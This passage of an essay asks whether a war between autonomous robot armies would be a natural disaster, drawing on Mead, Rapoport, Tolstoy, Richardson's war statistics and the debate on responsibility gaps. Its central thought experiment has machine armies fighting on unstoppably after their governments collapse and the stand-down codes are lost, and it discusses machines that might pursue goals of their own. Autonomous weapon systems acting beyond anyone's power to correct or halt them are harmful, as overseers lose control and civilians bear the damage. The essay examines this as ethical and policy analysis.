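Among the Andaman Islanders, only a peacemaking ceremony could end a war. On Mead's account, the way to end a war is as much a part of the invention as the fighting, but an army of machines could take over the fighting without any way to end it. She also thought that a bad invention lasts until somebody offers a better one. Trial by combat disappeared because trial by jury suited the times better, not because people thought combat unjust. For war to be replaced in the same way, people have to see its faults and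 believe they can invent something better, which machines that only carry out orders can't do.

### Fires and epidemics

In 1968 Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who opposed the Vietnam War, wrote an introduction to an abridged edition of *On War* in which he described three views of war. He compared Clausewitz's view to a game of strategy such as chess. In the second view, war is a drama whose last act brings lasting peace. In the third, the "cataclysmic" view, war is more like a fire or an epidemic. His model for the third view was Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, where generals only imagine that they direct events and the wisest of them, Kutuzov, naps during a council of war.

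Hundreds of thousands of men fight in Tolstoy's war, so war can resemble an epidemic even when people do all the fighting. Anyone who thinks machines would *turn* war into a natural disaster must therefore believe it isn't one already.

Rapoport thought war had partly become a natural disaster. *Fighting to Win* (Brewster, 1969), a hostile Marxist review, explains that he accepted Clausewitz's account of the wars of Clausewitz's time, which could benefit a state that gained territory, but thought that from the trenches of 1914 onwards, war between great powers harmed everyone. Brewster replied that Clausewitz's theory doesn't depend on states and applies to any two sides with aims and a place to fight over, including the sides in a revolution. If Brewster is right, the fall of both governments would not be enough to turn a war into a natural disaster, because somebody else might still be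 fighting for something.

Pijpers (1980), writing in the Dutch magazine *De Gids*, objected that Rapoport applied Tolstoy's view only to some wars, although Tolstoy meant it for all of them. He also doubted that eighteenth-century kings had ever controlled their wars. In France, four ministers shared responsibility for foreign policy while each also supervised several provinces, and the king's secret service often worked against official policy. Officials, soldiers and lenders struggled over decisions about war, and nobody could fully predict the outcome. Control over a war is therefore a matter of degree, and machines would reduce control that was already incomplete.

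The American writer Barbara Ehrenreich went further and left people out of the definition. In her book *Blood Rites* (1997), she suggested treating war as a "self-replicating pattern of activity" that may or may not need human participants. She pointed out that some ants fight wars and that computers can simulate battles with nobody taking part. In "War Without Humans", a 2011 essay in Guernica, she wrote that the idea no longer seemed so fanciful. Mass armies were slow, expensive and ineffective against scattered networks of fighters, and voters disliked casualties. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without robots but had 12,000 of them in the war by 2008.

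She also argued that war has repeatedly discarded the institutions that served it, and that it might discard people next. Fighting with blades on horseback favoured aristocrats, bows and guns favoured kings, and mass armies later helped to bring down the kings.

Mead had already described how war could replicate. The Pueblo Indians were peaceful, but their neighbours raided them, so they had to learn to fight defensively. War spread from one people to the next rather like a disease, without anyone having to plan it, but it still needed people to pass it on. Ehrenreich herself expected human desires, especially for scarce resources, to go on starting wars for some time.

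Her comparison with ants doesn't help much either, because ants feed themselves and produce more ants, which armed robots can't yet do on their own. Colonies of the same ant species often fight one another, so *An Encyclopedia of Pacifism* (Huxley, 1937) was wrong to call the resemblance to human war superficial on the grounds that ants fight other species whereas people kill their own.

Gallie's *Understanding War* (1990) better supports the idea that war has its own momentum. He argued that war became so destructive in the twentieth century mainly because it is cumulative by nature, and not mainly because of new technology. But somebody had to decide on each step of that build-up.

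### Attacks that look like bad weather

Lem also described how the victims of a war might be unable to tell that they were under attack. In his imagined twenty-first century, rain eats through roads and power lines, cattle fall ill and a hurricane hits the coast. Any of these could be an accident or an attack by microbe-sized machines, and investigators have no human saboteur to question. Some people argue that the calamities must be natural because they happen everywhere, while others conclude that every country is attacking every other. Governments stage crude "natural" disasters on their own territory so that their citizens will blame the enemy.

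Acts of war and natural events have already been hard to tell apart on a small scale. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to make rain and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. People on the ground could hardly have told the extra rain from an ordinary monsoon, and the Americans could not reliably measure how much they had added. In 1981 the US government probably mistook a natural event for an attack when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying poison over villages in Laos and Cambodia, where refugees had described a sticky yellow rain. Biologists found that samples of it were full of pollen, and concluded that the rain was the droppings of wild honeybees.

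In these cases, people don't know whether the harm was deliberate, which better evidence could resolve. Rain made by an air force is an attack even if nobody finds out. Lem's philosophers conclude that nobody can tell a deliberate misfortune from a blameless one, but his story shows only that nobody in it knows how. The doubt still matters because a government can't deter or make peace with an attacker it can't identify.

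A war between robot armies would probably create the reverse problem. The victims would know that machines were attacking them, but might find that nobody was directing the machines.

### Two armies without governments

Suppose two neighbouring countries go to war over a province with a large copper mine. Each leaves the fighting to a self-supplying robot army, with orders to take the province, hold it and destroy any machines that resist. The war ruins both capitals, both governments fall, and everyone who knew the codes for standing the armies down dies. Ten years later, the armies are still fighting. Several million people live in the countryside around them under local councils, which the machines don't recognise.

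Nobody alive intends this war. The ministers who did are dead, and they may not have meant it to last this long. The war resembles a forest fire set by an arsonist, which begins with an intention and then follows the wind. But the armies would look for another route when they reached a river, which a fire doesn't do. To guess where they would strike next, the councils would have to ask what each army was trying to achieve, as people do with an opponent, though this would be useless for predicting a storm.

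Nobody can make peace either. The councils could surrender their villages, but not an army. Human soldiers have sometimes made peace without permission, as some British and German units did for a few days at Christmas 1914. Machines could do this only if their designers had allowed it. In this respect the war is much like a hurricane, but only while the codes are missing. If somebody found a working set in the ruins, two people could end the war that afternoon.

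The war has also outlived its purpose. The governments wanted copper for their industries, but the armies now use it to build more robots to fight over the mine. Human wars have often continued after they stopped doing the people fighting them any good, as the war between Iran and Iraq did for years. In this war, though, there is no longer anyone who can notice the waste and act on it.

Regular patterns might seem to mark the war as natural, but human wars have them too. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, also studied the statistics of war. He took a list of 299 wars that began between 1500 and 1931, an average of about 0.69 a year, and compared it with what pure chance would produce. If wars start at random at an average rate of λ a year, the probability that exactly k of them start in a given year is

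P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

The match was close:

| New wars in a year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number of years | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| Number expected by chance | 216 | 150 | 52 | 12 | 2 |

Governments chose to start many of these wars, but the number of wars follows a steady statistical pattern, as the number of thunderstorms does. Road accidents do too, and nobody calls them natural. We therefore can't tell from these regularities whether a war is a human institution.

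Forecasts could still be useful to people living near such a war. In the models' lasting stalemate, each army loses about 3,000 machines a week. If each loss were independent, the weekly figure would usually stay within about 55 of that average. Real losses would come in bursts, so the variation would be much larger. The average might still be predictable even when next month's battles were not, just as a country's climate is easier to predict than its weather. In *War, Peace, and Everything*, Gaddis (2011) writes that Clausewitz and Tolstoy both looked for laws of history and failed, but anticipated chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow quickly.

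Unlike storms, the armies would also have a reason to break any pattern that made them easy to forecast. An army that always attacked at dawn would soon be ambushed, so each side would try to be unpredictable to the other, which would make it unpredictable to the villages as well.

### Who would be to blame

People can't blame anyone for a hurricane, but they might reasonably blame somebody for this war. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such blame is fair. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in machines that learn. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they can predict and control its behavior. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act in ways its makers could not have foreseen, and then it seems unfair to blame anyone.

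In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers can reply that they warned the army it might choose badly. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

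Several philosophers have since argued that this responsibility gap doesn't exist or can be closed. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior person should accept the blame in advance, as a condition of using the weapon. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers can't prevent every collapse, but society can decide how safe a bridge has to be. They argued that if a weapon meets a reasonable standard and still kills the wrong person, there may be nobody to blame, and that may be acceptable. If it doesn't meet the standard, the people who built or approved it are at fault. In 2019, Johannes Himmelreich argued that commanders have enough control to be responsible, even though they don't choose each target.

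Champagne and Tonkens's volunteer agrees to take the blame for what the weapons do, but that doesn't make the volunteer guilty of it. Himmelreich's argument is stronger when a commander could have chosen not to deploy the weapon than when an army has been redesigning itself for fifty years.

Blame is easier to assign for the two armies than for Sparrow's aircraft. His puzzle is about a single decision that nobody could predict. The ministers in the example released armies that only a few people knew how to stop. They didn't need to foresee any particular attack to see the danger in that, so they were at least reckless. But the survivors have nobody to punish or to ask for compensation, because the ministers are dead and their states no longer exist.

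A disaster that is somebody's fault can still be natural in other ways. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released about two dozen rabbits on his estate so he could hunt them. Their descendants numbered in the hundreds of millions by the 1940s and stripped huge areas of grass. Australians still blame Austin, even though the rabbits spread by ordinary biology.

### Disasters are not simply natural

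Comparing the war to a hurricane also assumes that hurricanes cause natural disasters. Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner disputed this idea in their 1976 *Nature* paper "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters". They observed that disasters were becoming more common, with no sign that the Earth had become more violent, and concluded that people must have become more vulnerable, especially in poor countries. An earthquake becomes a disaster only when it strikes people who live in weak houses or on unstable slopes.

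Two earthquakes in 2010 illustrate the point. The one in Chile was of magnitude 8.8 and killed about 500 people. The one in Haiti was of magnitude 7.0 and killed at least 100,000. Each step of one in magnitude multiplies the energy released by about 32, so the earthquake in Chile released

10^(1.5 × 1.8) ≈ 500

times as much energy. Haiti's was shallow and close to the capital, which accounts for some of the difference, but Chile also had strict building rules and enforced them.

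If O'Keefe and his colleagues are right, calling a machine war a natural disaster would add people to the list of those responsible and excuse nobody. The ministers would still be responsible for the armies, and others for leaving poor families beside a copper mine that robots were fighting over.

If a government lost control of its army, its officials would have a reason to prefer the older meaning, because comparing the war to an earthquake would help them avoid explaining why the army had no off-switch.

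### Whose war it would be

In *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Michael Ferguson, a US Army officer, argues that machines will not take people out of war. He starts from fear, honour and interest, the motives that Athenian envoys give for their city's empire in Thucydides's history. He argues that machines have only the interests people give them, so a war between unmanned forces would still express human passions. Those passions would make the war easier to start and harder to finish. Human supervision would not make it humane either. People decided to burn Tokyo in March 1945, when American bombers killed more than 100,000 of its inhabitants in one raid.

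Ferguson also expects people to remain the real targets. Destroying equipment rarely forces a government to accept terms, but human suffering can. If soldiers are out of reach, an enemy may attack the engineers and factory workers who make the machines. He cites a Russian plot, foiled in 2024, to kill the head of a German arms company that supplied Ukraine.

His argument fits any war that somebody is still directing, but it needs some adjustment for the two armies in the example. Their goals still come from people, so in that sense the war keeps its human core, but nobody can revise those goals. His reason for attacking civilians would also disappear, because there would be no government left to persuade by making them suffer. The machines might therefore be less likely to hunt people deliberately, but they would be no less likely to destroy a village that stood between them and the mine.

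In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson agrees that people invented war, but thinks it "may cease to be human" if advanced machines stop being tools and pursue their own goals. In 2023 he thought this was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, though no machine has yet gone to war for its own reasons.

If machines did fight for reasons of their own, their war would be no more natural than a human one. They might have borders, rules, treaties and something like Mead's peacemaking ceremony, which would make war their institution. To people living nearby, it could still feel like a natural disaster whatever its politics, much as human wars must to animals. During Mozambique's civil war, which ended in 1992, fighters and hunters killed about nine-tenths of the elephants in Gorongosa National Park.

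People would be better off than elephants because they could try to talk to the machines. An army that wanted something might agree to leave the villages alone in return for safe access to the mine. The two armies in the example would be harder to bargain with, because they pursue a goal relentlessly and have no authority to settle for less.

### From diplomacy to relief

In a foreword to a book on peace research, Rapoport wrote that different conceptions of war lead to different ideas about how to prevent it. Someone who sees war as an instrument tries to make it unprofitable, through threats, alliances and negotiations. Threats work only on an enemy who values something and can change course, and negotiations work only with one who can keep a promise. Neither would be much use against the two armies, so the councils would have to borrow methods from people who deal with storms, fires and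 disease.

The first step would be to forecast attacks. Outsiders could watch the factories by satellite, estimate how many robots they were producing, and warn the villages when an army was building up. As with volcanic eruptions, forecasters could tell that an attack was becoming more likely but could seldom predict the day.

People could shelter in cellars and under anti-drone nets, but moving away would probably save more lives. Both armies need mines, power lines and solar farms, so the most dangerous places to live would be near them. Those places would also be some of the most valuable, and families who left might have no other way to earn a living.

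Containment is harder. Firefighters stop a forest fire by removing the fuel in front of it, and people could likewise clear scrap metal and dismantle unused power lines at the edge of the fighting, but the armies might treat this as an attack. Barriers also have a poor record against things that reproduce. Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long to keep out the descendants of Austin's rabbits, but some had crossed before workers finished it. In 1950, government scientists released a virus that killed most of the rabbits, but the survivors became resistant. Malicious software might similarly disable most of a robot army, and the remaining robots might become resistant and rebuild its numbers.

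Relief workers could not wait for the war to end before going in, as they can with a storm. The Red Cross normally negotiates safe passage with both sides of a war, but here it could rely only on lulls in the fighting, or on designers having built the machines to recognise its emblem. The United Nations normally sends aid with the consent of the country concerned, but no government would exist to give that consent.

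Whether the damage was called war or a natural disaster could even decide who paid for it. Insurance against storms is common, but most policies exclude war. After the NotPetya worm struck Merck, the company's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was a hostile or warlike act. An American appeals court ruled against them in 2023. Some policies exclude only the acts of governments and their armed forces, so lawyers could argue for years over whether that exclusion applied to robots whose government had disappeared.

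Treating the war as a disaster would save lives, but it could also lead people to stop trying to end it. It need not, since Rapoport compared war to fires and epidemics, which people do stop. Brewster reports that he thought of war as a catastrophe that people might be able to avoid. Smallpox was entirely natural and killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, but health workers ended it by finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case was in 1977. The councils could try to end the war in a similar way, by finding the armies' factories and shutting them down one at a time, while somebody else kept looking for the codes.
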